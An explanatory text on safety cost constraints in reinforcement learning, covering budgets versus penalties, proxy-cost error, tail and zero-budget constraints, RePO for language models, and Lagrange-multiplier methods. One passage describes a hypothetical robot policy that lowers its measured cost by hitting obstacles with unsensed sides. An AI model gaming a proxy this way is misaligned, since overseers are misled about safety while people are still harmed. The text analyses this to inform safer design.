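# Safety cost constraints in learned policies: satisfaction in training, satisfaction after deployment, and gameable proxy costs

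## Rewards, costs and budgets

A safety cost constraint limits the harm that a learned policy may cause while it pursues a goal. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program acts, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Constrained reinforcement learning adds at least one more number, a cost, which the program must keep below a stated limit while it raises the reward. Researchers have worked on such constraints mostly with simulated robots, and more recently with language models, where the cost represents harmful answers.

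Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action (turn left, slow down, wait) in each situation. An episode is one run from start to finish, here a working shift. The robot receives a reward of 1 for every parcel it delivers, and the total over the shift is its return. Returns differ from shift to shift because people get in the way and the policy may act at random. Designers therefore look at the expected return, which is the average over many shifts. A separate counter adds 1 whenever the robot collides with something, and the average total per shift is the policy's expected cost. The budget is the highest expected cost the designers will accept, say 10 collisions a shift. A policy that stays within the budget is feasible.

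### The constrained problem

The mathematical model behind ordinary reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost function C and a budget d. Write J_R(π) for the expected return of a policy π and J_C(π) for its expected cost. The problem is then:

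maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R(π) = E[r_0 + r_1 + … + r_T] and J_C(π) = E[c_0 + c_1 + … + c_T]. Here r_t and c_t are the reward and the cost at step t, T is the last step of the episode, and E is the average over episodes in which the robot follows π. Some works, among them Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use an endless sum instead and multiply the terms at step t by γ^t, with γ below 1, so that later steps weigh less. A designer who worries about several harms gives each its own cost and its own budget, and a feasible policy has to meet them all.

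The formulation goes back to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) calls it the field's prevalent formalism, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on humanoid and flying robots, still uses it as the standard form. Linear programming finds the best feasible policy exactly when there are few states and the transition probabilities are known. Neither condition holds for a robot with dozens of joint readings and a neural network for a policy, so the learner has to estimate J_R and J_C, with some error, from the episodes it has sampled.

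With a budget of 10, a policy with an expected cost of 10.1 is unacceptable however many parcels it delivers, and a policy at 10 gains nothing by going down to 5. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) defend this rule in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost no longer makes the system usefully safer, and that the budget marks this point. The argument fits motor torque well, because a motor running below its rated torque suffers no damage and reducing the torque further makes it no safer. It fits collisions less well. Every collision avoided is worth something, so a budget of 10 reflects what someone will tolerate more than a natural threshold. In either case, someone has to choose the number. Safety Gym, the suite of simulated robot tasks published with the paper, supplies the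 costs (by default 1 for a step with an unsafe contact, 0 otherwise) and leaves the budget to the user.

### Why a budget and not a fixed penalty

A simpler way to discourage collisions is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each one and train as usual. Ray and colleagues object that a designer cannot work out before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the policy will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the policy may learn nothing. They also object that a fixed penalty sets no limit on the cost during training, even if it eventually leads to a safe policy.

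An example shows why the right penalty is hard to find. Suppose the delivery robot can spend its shift in the main corridor, where it delivers 12 parcels and collides 16 times, or in the back corridor, where it delivers 8 and collides 4 times. If the budget is an average of 10 collisions per shift, the best policy picks a corridor by tossing a fair coin at the start of each shift. It averages 10 parcels and 10 collisions, though half of the shifts still have 16 collisions. Now suppose that, instead of setting a budget, we subtract w parcels from the robot's score for each collision. The main corridor then scores 12 − 16w and the back corridor 8 − 4w, which are equal at w = 1/3. With a smaller penalty, the best policy always uses the main corridor and has 16 collisions a shift, while a larger penalty makes it always use the back corridor, where it has 4 collisions but delivers two fewer parcels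 than the budget would have allowed. At exactly 1/3, every mixture of the two corridors scores the same, so the training signal doesn't favour the even mixture that meets the budget.

Researchers have seen the same jump in training as in the invented corridor example. Achiam and colleagues rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and assigned a cost for leaving a safe zone narrower than that circle. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot earned reward but incurred massive costs, while with a coefficient of 5 it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, report a comparable gap outside reinforcement learning. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, and tried 20 penalty coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest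 left the average at 54% or below, the six largest pushed it to 75% or more, and none produced an average of 70%. A finer search might have found a coefficient that did, as they acknowledge, but each attempt requires a full training run.

A suitable coefficient is hard to choose partly because it depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which the learner does not know, as Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) point out in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. For some tasks, no coefficient works. In their example, a patrolling robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible at a station between them. If one region has the higher weight, the best policy abandons the other. If the weights are equal, policies that meet both requirements at best tie with policies that neglect a region. The general reason,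 given in *ReLOAD* (2023), is that a problem with a single fixed reward always has a deterministic best policy, whereas the best policy of a CMDP may have to be random, like the coin toss between the corridors. This also causes problems for methods that adjust the penalty during training with a Lagrange multiplier, since at every moment they too use a weighted sum.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that budgets provide more accountability than penalty coefficients. A budget is a claim about the finished system that an outsider can check, and raising it visibly relaxes the requirement. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning.

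Fixed penalties still have uses. Ramirez and colleagues grant that moderate tuning is often good enough, and that a penalty is the more natural choice for soft preferences and for proxies with no clear threshold. Many safety costs are proxies of this kind. But a team that tries one penalty after another still needs some level of cost at which to stop, and once it writes that level down it has a budget, whatever algorithm it uses to get there. The strongest part of the case against fixed penalties is therefore that teams should state the level of cost they will accept.

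The objection about safety during learning is a weaker argument for CMDPs. The definition above picks the best feasible policy, but it doesn't specify how to reach that policy without exceeding the budget during training, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge. Compliance during learning depends on the algorithm and needs to be measured separately.

### Three measures

Ray and colleagues judge a training run by the final policy's average return, its average cost per episode, and what they call the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of training steps. Their experiments use episodes of 1,000 steps and a budget of 25 per episode, so a run that met the budget on average throughout training would have a cost rate of 0.025 or less.

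The final cost and the cost rate can easily differ. Suppose the delivery robot trains for 1,000 shifts, with 40 collisions a shift in the first 200 and 9 a shift in the remaining 800. The final policy is within its budget of 10 collisions a shift, but the whole training run produced 8,000 + 7,200 = 15,200 collisions, or 15.2 a shift, which is about 50% over budget. That excess hardly matters if the robot trained in a simulator, but in a real building the collisions damage walls and bruise people.

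Ray and colleagues rank any policy that exceeds its cost budget below every policy that stays within it, regardless of return. When two policies stay within budget and have trained for equally long, one is better if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run with widely varying costs can have the same cost rate as a steady one, and that high costs early in a very long run can have almost no effect on the average.

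### From the training record to the harm in use

Kushwaha and colleagues define the goal of safe reinforcement learning as high reward with constraints satisfied during both training and deployment. All three measures above come from training and from the cost signal that the designers installed. People outside the laboratory care about the harm caused by the released policy, the one trained policy that goes into use. The measures can differ from that harm for two reasons. First, the cost signal is a proxy cost, a measurable substitute for the true cost, which is the harm that the designers want to limit, whether or not they can measure it. Second, the conditions of deployment may differ from those of training.

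For any released policy, the following holds exactly:

true cost in deployment − budget
= (measured proxy cost in training − budget)
+ estimation error
+ change of the proxy cost from training to deployment
+ proxy error in deployment.

Estimation error is the policy's expected proxy cost under training conditions minus the measured figure. The change term is its expected proxy cost in deployment minus its expected proxy cost under training conditions. Proxy error is the true cost in deployment minus the proxy cost in deployment. The identity holds because every intermediate quantity on the right-hand side occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves only the true cost in deployment minus the budget. It assumes nothing about the algorithm or the robot, but the proxy cost and the true cost must share a unit because one is subtracted from the other.

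The delivery robot has a budget of 10 collisions a shift, and its designers count collisions with a pressure sensor on the front bumper. In a short test under training conditions, the sensor registers an average of 9 a shift, so the policy appears to comply with a margin of 1. The test happened to have slightly fewer collisions than usual, and over many more shifts the average would have been 10, an estimation error of +1. The customer's building has narrower corridors and more people than the training site, which raises the sensor's count to 13, a change of +3. The sensor also misses 4 scrapes a shift along the robot's sides, so the true cost is 17. In terms of the identity, −1 + 1 + 3 + 4 = 7, so the policy exceeds its budget by 7 collisions a shift even though every entry in the training record is correct.

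The constraint acts directly on only one bracket, the measured cost minus the budget. Staying below the budget brings no benefit in training and usually lowers the reward, so a successful algorithm settles close to the limit. In the two simplest tasks that Achiam and colleagues tried, their method held the cost almost exactly at the limit. When that bracket is near zero, any net positive error in the other three terms becomes a violation.

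The errors need not be positive. Achiam and colleagues constrained the original cost plus a learned estimate of the probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state. Since that estimate is never negative, the proxy error measured against the original cost is zero or below. A simpler precaution is to train against a smaller budget. If the designers of the delivery robot knew that the three errors added up to at most 8, a measured cost of 2 or less would guarantee a true cost of 10 or less. But that bound is hard to establish. More test shifts narrow the estimation error, and trials in the customer's building reveal the change. To bound the proxy error, however, someone has to observe the true cost at least some of the time, and designers often choose a proxy because they can't observe the true cost.

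Safety Gym contains a small proxy error by design. The easier version of its navigation task includes a fragile vase, but the robot incurs no cost for hitting it. A policy could break the vase in every episode and still have a perfect cost record. Critics of constrained reinforcement learning have this sort of omission in mind when they object that a constraint merely moves the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues reply that designers can learn cost functions from human judgements, as they already do with rewards. They also conjecture that a learned prohibition, such as one against striking people, will transfer between tasks better than a learned reward does. Their experiments do not test either idea, and a learned cost is still a proxy with its own error.

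The terms are also not independent. A policy that learns to brush past obstacles with its side, where there is no sensor, lowers the measured cost and raises the proxy error by the same amount. The identity still holds and the training record improves, but the building is no safer. A fixed penalty on the same sensor would not prevent this, nor would it protect against the change between training and deployment. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a constraint met on training data may fail on new data, but note that requirements enforced through penalties need not generalise any better.

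The identity covers only the released policy, so none of its terms include the 15,200 collisions from the training run. If the robot learned in a real building, those collisions have already done their damage, even if the final policy keeps the true cost below 10 permanently. Conversely, a training run without violations does not ensure safety after deployment, because the customer's corridors are still just as narrow and the robot still has no sensor on its sides.

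## What a constraint limits: averages, bad tails or every violation

The delivery robot that tossed a coin between two corridors met its budget only on average, since half of its shifts had 16 collisions. Designers can instead limit how often episodes go over budget, limit the cost of the worst episodes, or forbid violations altogether. These constraints lead to very different policies when most of the harm falls in a few episodes.

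### Five kinds of constraint

The total cost of one episode is Z = c_0 + c_1 + … + c_T. Z varies from episode to episode, and each constraint below restricts a different feature of its distribution. P denotes probability when the robot follows the policy, and costs are never negative unless stated otherwise.

- Expected cost: E[Z] ≤ d. This is the CMDP constraint J_C(π) ≤ d.
- Chance constraint: P(Z > d) ≤ p. At most a share p of episodes goes over budget.
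- Conditional value at risk (CVaR): CVaR_ε(Z) ≤ d, where CVaR_ε(Z) is the mean cost of the worst share ε of episodes. In symbols, CVaR_ε(Z) = (1/ε) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − ε to 1. F⁻¹(u) is the u-quantile, the smallest cost that at least a share u of episodes does not exceed.
- Constraint at every state: P(c_t ≤ w at every step t) = 1. No step ever costs more than w, whatever state the robot has reached.
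- Almost-sure constraint: P(Z ≤ d) = 1. Every episode stays within the budget, apart from events of probability zero.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations, which cover all of these except CVaR. Its chance constraint, the d = 0 case above, limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. The survey also lists a weaker rule, E[c_t] ≤ w at each step t, which still averages over episodes.

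For the same budget d, the almost-sure constraint implies the CVaR constraint, because if no episode costs more than d, the worst ones can't average more than d. The CVaR constraint implies the expected-cost constraint, because the average cost of the worst episodes is at least the average cost of all episodes. The CVaR constraint also implies the chance constraint with p = ε, because if a share ε of episodes cost more than d, their average cost would exceed d too.

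None of these implications holds in reverse, and the expected-cost and chance constraints do not imply each other. A policy that incurs a cost of 25.1 in 79% of episodes and zero in the rest has a mean cost below 20, so it meets an average budget of 25 while exceeding it in most episodes. Conversely, a chance constraint that allows 5% of episodes to exceed the budget allows them to exceed it by any amount, so the mean cost can still be over budget.

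Per-step limits and limits on the total are also related. A limit of w per step caps the total at (T + 1)w, which is loose in a long episode. Wachi and colleagues show that an almost-sure limit on the total is equivalent to a per-step limit that shrinks as the robot uses up its budget. With a budget of 25, a robot that has used 22 may use at most 3 on its next step. To follow such a rule, the policy's actions must depend on how much budget remains.

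When the budget is zero, the expected-cost, CVaR and almost-sure constraints, and the per-step constraint with w = 0, are all equivalent, because non-negative costs can average zero only if they are zero in every episode. Only a chance constraint with p above zero still allows violations.

### One policy under each constraint

Suppose a policy costs 0 in 95% of its episodes and 400 in the other 5%. Its mean cost is 0.05 × 400 = 20. Suppose also that each unsafe step costs 1, as in Safety Gym, so that a bad episode has 400 unsafe steps out of 1,000. With a budget of 25, the constraints give these verdicts:

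| Constraint | Requirement | The policy's value | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | mean of at most 25 | 20 | yes |
| Chance, p = 5% | at most 5% of episodes above 25 | 5% | yes, exactly |
| Chance, p = 1% | at most 1% of episodes above 25 | 5% | no |
| CVaR, ε = 5% | mean of the worst 5% at most 25 | 400 | no |
| Every state, w = 0 | no unsafe step | 400 unsafe steps in a bad episode | no |
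| Almost sure | every episode at most 25 | 400 in a bad episode | no |

Suppose the budget is 25 per episode, and a policy incurs a cost of 400 in one episode out of twenty and zero in the rest. Its average cost is 20, so it satisfies a constraint on the average. A constraint on conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead limits the average cost of the worst fraction ε of episodes. That average is 200 for the worst 10% of episodes and 40 for the worst half, and it falls to 25 only when ε reaches 80%. A designer who chooses CVaR therefore has to justify both the budget and ε.

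If costs are non-negative, CVaR_ε(Z) is at most E[Z]/ε, so the mean does place some limit on the tail. For a mean of 20 and ε = 5%, that limit is 400, which the example reaches. Similarly, the probability of at least one unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so designers can enforce a chance constraint by limiting that average. But this substitute can be far too strict. To guarantee violations in at most 5% of episodes, it sets a budget of 0.05 unsafe steps per episode. The policy in the example has violations in exactly 5% of its episodes, but it averages 20 unsafe steps per episode, which is 400 times the budget.

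The constraints also differ in what a learner must estimate. For the expected cost, it averages the episode totals. Even that average is noisy here, because Z has a standard deviation of about 87, so the average of 100 episodes has a standard error of about 9, more than the gap between 20 and 25. For a chance constraint, the learner must estimate how often bad episodes occur, and a run of 20 episodes has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of containing none. A release decision therefore calls for a formal statistical test. An estimate of CVaR for the worst 5% uses only five of every 100 episodes.

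No number of episodes without violations can prove that a policy satisfies an almost-sure constraint. A proof needs assumptions about how the environment responds to actions. Wachi and colleagues report that even for chance constraints, most researchers resort to approximations or to assumptions such as known linear dynamics. To satisfy a constraint at every state, the policy must also predict an action's safety cost before taking it.

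### Safety compensation

The policy in the example has to avoid cost in most episodes to keep its average within the limit despite the bad ones. When costs can be negative, a very safe episode can offset a harmful one. This happens with language models, where an episode is one prompt and the model's response, and a cost model gives harmful responses positive scores and safe ones negative scores. Safe RLHF, a representative method for training such models under a constraint, keeps the average score at or below a limit such as zero.

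A constraint on average cost lets very safe answers offset harmful ones, a problem that Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their illustration, a model's answer to one prompt has a cost of −10 and its answer to another has a cost of +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a budget of zero, but the extreme caution of the first answer does nothing for the person harmed by the second. In their training experiment, Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with a constraint on the average did not make the model safer, because it already met the constraint.

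Their remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost C with max(C, 0) before averaging. In the illustration, the two scores become 0 and 5, so the average is 2.5 and the model exceeds a budget of zero. The rectified average can be zero only if the model never gives an answer that the cost model scores as harmful.

In each round of training, RePO sorts a batch of answers by the sign of their cost. It trains on the safe ones for helpfulness alone, and on the unsafe ones for helpfulness minus λ times the cost. The weight λ grows in proportion to the rectified average, so it rises as long as any sampled answer is unsafe, and it never falls. Peng and colleagues prove that if λ can grow without limit, the problem is equivalent to forbidding every violation. But they cap λ to keep training under control. With a cap, an answer's helpfulness can still outweigh the penalty for a small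 violation, so the proof does not apply to the models they trained.

The improvement was still large. Peng and colleagues tested RePO on two language models, Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, and compared it with Safe RLHF and SACPO, another method that constrains the average. The first two columns of figures below come from the cost model and the last from GPT-4 acting as a judge.

| Starting model and method | Average cost | Safe answers, cost model | Safe answers, GPT-4 |
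|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B, SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

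On Llama, Safe RLHF brought the average cost well below zero but still left 23% of answers unsafe. The Alpaca results are better evidence for rectification itself, because Safe RLHF and RePO reached similar average costs there, but Safe RLHF left 9.4% of answers unsafe and RePO left 3.9%. RePO also raised the average helpfulness reward, by 1.01 on Alpaca and 0.16 on Llama, while Safe RLHF lowered it on both.

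Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the rectification step alone. That is a little generous for Alpaca, where Safe RLHF's developers had already released their own trained model, and differences in tuning may explain part of the gap. The cost model that rated 96.1% of answers safe also supplied the costs in training. GPT-4, judging a largely different set of prompts, rated 28% of RePO's Alpaca answers unsafe. So the stricter constraint mostly stopped safe answers to some prompts from offsetting unsafe answers to others, but violations remained even though the constraint formally allows none.

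### Setting the budget to zero

In robot tasks the costs are usually non-negative, so a budget of zero for the average cost forbids every violation. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark with 72 combinations of robot, task and obstacle, was an early large test of that setting. It set the budget to zero for seven constrained algorithms. All seven learned to earn more reward, and they generally incurred less cost than an unconstrained baseline, but the standard ones had difficulty reaching zero violations.

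Two of the seven algorithms add a component that replaces a proposed action with a nearby one predicted to be safe. Zhao and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how these two compare overall with the other five. One of the two uses a linear model to predict how an action will change the cost, and they clearly report that this worked for a drone and a three-jointed arm but failed for a four-legged robot with more complicated dynamics.

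*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) explains why standard algorithms do badly when the cost budget is zero. A method that adjusts a multiplier raises it when the cost is over budget and lowers it when the cost is under. Since cost can't go below zero, the multiplier can never fall, and the result depends heavily on its initial value. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), by Achiam and colleagues, has a different weakness. When it finds no feasible policy close to the current one, it ignores reward and cuts cost as fast as it can.

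Suppose a robot can enter a room where one action earns a reward and another causes an accident. The best policy is to enter and always take the first action. But a robot that still chooses at random inside the room can lower its safety cost by staying out, and CPO's updates never make it more likely to enter. It learns to avoid accidents but not to earn the reward.

SB-TRPO asks for less cost reduction at each update. Like CPO, it searches only among policies close to the current one, a set called the trust region. It finds the lowest expected cost c* within that set and requires the new policy to achieve a fraction β of the possible reduction:

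J_C(new policy) ≤ J_C(current policy) − β · (J_C(current policy) − c*).

If the current cost is 40 and the lowest reachable cost is 30, then β = 0.75 requires a cost of 32.5 or less, and the algorithm raises the reward within that limit. Setting β = 1 gives CPO. In practice, SB-TRPO computes one step that is best for reward and one that is best for cost, then mixes them with just enough weight on the cost step to meet the requirement. Wagner and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the exact version converges to the lowest possible cost and, if β is below 1, also to the highest reward compatible with that cost. For the practical version, they prove only that small enough steps reduce the cost and do not reduce the reward if the two goals don't conflict locally.

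The tests compared SB-TRPO with ten other algorithms on seven simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym, all with a budget of zero. The safety probability is the share of episodes without any violation. The safe reward is the average return when the return of any episode with a violation is counted as 0. The table compares SB-TRPO with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, a common multiplier method, and gives the safety probability first in each cell.

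| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99%, 7.5 | 99%, 0.96 | 86%, 7.5 |
| Point Push | 79%, 0.33 | 77%, −1.2 | 59%, −0.29 |
| Car Push | 71%, 0.38 | 93%, −1.3 | 65%, −0.13 |
| Point Goal | 68%, 1.6 | 86%, −1.3 | 47%, 1.3 |
| Car Goal | 66%, 1.4 | 82%, −0.73 | 45%, 1.2 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100%, 860 | 100%, 880 | 58%, 510 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 98%, 48 | 99%, −3.8 | 57%, 18 |

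CPO was safer than SB-TRPO on three of the four hardest tasks, but its safe reward was negative on all four, while SB-TRPO did useful work on every task. SB-TRPO still earned less reward than some less safe methods. On Car Circle, another multiplier method, TRPO-Lagrangian, had a return of 13 with 81% of episodes free of violations, compared with 7.5 and 99% for SB-TRPO. On Point Goal, an algorithm called CUP had a return of 7.2, compared with 2.4 for SB-TRPO, but only 15% of CUP's episodes were free of violations.

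The Goal tasks also include a real case like the 5% example. SB-TRPO's mean cost there was 18, below the usual budget of 25, but about a third of its episodes contained a violation. The mean cost of those episodes must have been about 55.

Wagner and colleagues object to positive budgets because they consider no amount of catastrophic failure acceptable, and because a positive budget is one more setting to tune. The level of violation needed for learning to progress ranges from about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks to well below 1 on the velocity tasks. When they gave the other algorithms a budget of 15, the policies became less safe on the easier tasks with little gain in reward, and clearly less safe on the harder tasks with a modest gain.

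SB-TRPO still has a parameter to tune, β. Varying it between 0.6 and 0.9 produced an almost linear tradeoff between reward and safety in the trained policies. In theory every β leads to the same minimum cost, but after 20 million training steps the choice of β still affected how many episodes had violations. The advantage of β over a positive budget is that a single value, 0.75, worked on all seven tasks. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards in deployment because no algorithm came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks.

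### Constraining the worst episodes

A CVaR constraint is stricter than a limit on average cost but looser than a ban on every violation. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) train a network to predict the whole distribution of future cost. They compute each action's CVaR from the upper quantiles of that distribution, and the policy maximises reward minus λ times the CVaR. They adjust λ separately, using the CVaR of total costs in recent episodes, so high costs in those episodes will still raise λ if the network underestimates the tail.

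They also show that if the network's predicted quantiles have a root mean squared error of q, its CVaR estimate for the worst fraction ε of episodes is wrong by at most q/√ε. That limit is about 4.5q for the worst 5% of episodes and 1.4q for the worst half, so a constraint further out in the tail needs a more accurate network.

The algorithm stayed below the budget of 25 on all ten Safety Gymnasium tasks and had the lowest mean cost on seven, including one tie. Its returns were uneven. It had the highest return of the six algorithms on a four-legged running task, but on Point Circle its return was 46.7 at a cost of 19.2, while a multiplier method had a return of 69.6 at a cost of 4.0. In a driving simulator with random traffic and a budget of 0.1, none of the algorithms met the constraint.

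These results are weaker evidence for tail constraints than they appear, because the main comparison reports average costs but not CVaR. Keswani and colleagues varied ε and found that smaller values led to lower average costs with similar returns. But a CVaR limit of 25 is always at least as strict as an average limit of 25, so we should expect lower average costs. A stronger test would compare the CVaR constraint with an average constraint set at a lower limit, and check which policy has lower costs in its worst episodes. The algorithm also adds random noise when training its reward predictors (the "Langevin" in its name), which accounts for some of its advantage.

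### When an average is enough

Expected-cost constraints are popular largely because they are easy to train with. Reward and cost add up over an episode in the same way, so reward minus λ times cost is also a reward, and any standard algorithm can maximise it. Wachi and colleagues find that constraints requiring safety with probability 1 usually make policies safer but lower their reward, and they say the choice depends on how much safety an application needs.

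In many cases, the kind of harm can determine which constraint to use. If the cost measures wear on a gearbox, the policy in the 5% example is better than one that costs 30 in every episode, because over 1,000 episodes it causes about 20,000 units of wear instead of 30,000. An average constraint with a budget of 25 correctly accepts the first policy and rejects the second. The same holds for battery use, and for response delays when only the total time lost matters. But if an episode injures someone once its cost passes 100, the average constraint picks the wrong policy, because the first policy injures someone in one episode out of twenty and the second never does.

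Part of this problem comes from the cost function. Designers could instead assign a cost of 1 at the end of any episode whose total passed 100, and 0 otherwise. The expected value of that cost is the probability of an injury, so an ordinary constraint on its average is a chance constraint. The policy would need to track the original cost so far, and the learner would get only one cost signal per episode, nearly always 0. Wagner and colleagues suspect that such sparse cost signals are one reason every algorithm fell short of perfect safety.

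There is a strong case for a stricter constraint on injuries and irreversible damage, because a safe episode doesn't repair the harm done in another. But a budget of zero is only a training target, and Wagner and colleagues' best compromise on Car Goal still violated it in 34% of episodes. In random traffic, there may be no policy that avoids every collision. A team that trains towards zero therefore still has to decide before release what probability of a violation it will accept.

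## How a Lagrange multiplier enforces a budget

Once a team has chosen a budget for the average cost, the training algorithm has to find a policy that meets it. The most common method subtracts a penalty from the reward for each unit of cost, as in the corridor example, but adjusts the size of the penalty during training. This adjustable penalty is a Lagrange multiplier, written λ. It rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.

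### The Lagrangian and its update

The method combines reward, cost and budget in one formula, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

If a policy is over budget, raising λ lowers L without limit. If it is within budget, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals J_R(π). Maximising this smallest value over all policies therefore rules out every policy that is over budget and leaves the one with the highest J_R(π) among the rest, which is the solution to the original constrained problem.

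Algorithms work in the opposite order. They hold λ fixed, look for a policy that maximises L, and then adjust λ. With λ fixed, the term λd is a constant, so the search for a policy is ordinary reinforcement learning with r_t − λc_t as the reward at each step. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C(π) − d), so a step of size η in the direction that lowers L gives the update

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)).

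The maximum stops λ from becoming negative, because a negative λ would reward the policy for causing harm.

### A worked example

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two actions. The risky action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the safe action has a reward and cost of 0. The budget is an average cost of 0.3, so the best feasible policy takes the risky action 30% of the time. Subtracting the penalty gives the risky action a score of 1 − λ and the safe action a score of 0. The learner picks the action with the higher score and takes the safe action when they tie. λ starts at 0 and η is 0.1, so a risky round raises λ by 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and a safe round lowers it by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03.

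| Round | λ before | Action | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | risky | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.07 | risky | 0.14 |
| 15 | 0.98 | risky | 1.05 |
| 16 | 1.05 | safe | 1.02 |
| 17 | 1.02 | safe | 0.99 |
| 18 | 0.99 | risky | 1.06 |
| 19 | 1.06 | safe | 1.03 |
| 20 | 1.03 | safe | 1.00 |
| 21 | 1.00 | safe (tie) | 0.97 |
| 22 | 0.97 | risky | 1.04 |

The learner takes the risky action for 15 rounds in a row. After that, λ moves between 0.97 and 1.06 in a ten-round cycle, and the learner takes the risky action in three of those rounds. The average cost over a cycle is exactly 0.3, but each round has a cost of either 0 or 1.

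### Two speeds of learning

In the example, the learner immediately finds the best action for each λ. A neural network needs many updates, and if λ changes faster than the policy can adapt, each change in λ is based on a policy that is still adapting to an earlier value. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) therefore uses two timescales. Both step sizes shrink during training, but the step size for λ shrinks faster, so its ratio to the policy's step size goes to zero and λ stays almost constant while the policy adapts.

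Under standard technical conditions, this process provably converges to a fixed point that is feasible but only locally optimal, provided that every local minimum of the cost is within budget. Otherwise, the policy could get stuck over budget at a point where no small change lowers its cost.

Tessler and colleagues trained six simulated robots with a limit of 25% on average motor torque, and compared a learned λ with fixed values of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. With the learned λ, three robots stayed under the limit and the other three ended slightly above it, at 25.2%, 26% and 26.7%. For the humanoid robot, no fixed value met the limit, while the learned λ brought torque down to 24.3%.

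The learned λ did badly on a two-legged walker. Training with λ = 0 already met the torque limit, with a torque of 24.6% and a reward of 3,364, so the constraint should have made no difference. The run with a learned λ ended with slightly more torque and a reward of only 592. The constraint itself is unlikely to explain the low reward, which suggests that a changing penalty can disrupt learning.

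### Duality

Reversing the order of the two optimisations could in principle change the answer. Let D(λ) be the largest value of L that any policy can reach at a given λ. A feasible policy has J_C − d ≤ 0, so its L is at least as large as its expected return. D(λ) is therefore never below P*, the best expected return of any feasible policy. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest value of D(λ) and P*. If the gap is zero, adjusting λ can find P*.

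In the two-action example, a policy that takes the risky action with probability p has L = p(1 − λ) + 0.3λ. The best p is 1 when λ is below 1 and 0 when λ is above 1, which gives

D(λ) = 1 − 0.7λ for λ ≤ 1, and D(λ) = 0.3λ for λ ≥ 1.

The minimum of D is 0.3, at λ = 1. The best feasible policy also earns 0.3, so there is no gap. This result requires policies that can choose actions at random. If every policy had to always take the same action, only the safe action would be feasible, with a reward of 0. The minimum of D would still be 0.3, leaving a gap of 0.3.

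Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the gap is zero for CMDPs in general, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy has a cost strictly below the budget (Slater's condition). The theorem allows any randomized policy, not just those that a particular neural network can represent. Slater's condition fails when costs are non-negative and the budget is zero, because no policy can have a cost below zero, so the theorem does not cover the zero-budget problems discussed earlier.

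The proof uses how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. For any two policies, there is a third whose visit frequencies are a weighted average of theirs, and its reward and cost are the same weighted average. The best achievable reward, plotted against the budget, therefore never bends upwards, which is enough to make the gap zero. The optimal multiplier is the slope of that curve at the chosen budget. In the two-action example, raising the budget by 0.1 allows 0.1 more reward, so the slope is 1. In the corridor example, four extra parcels came with 12 extra collisions, so the slope is 1/3, the penalty at which the corridors tied.

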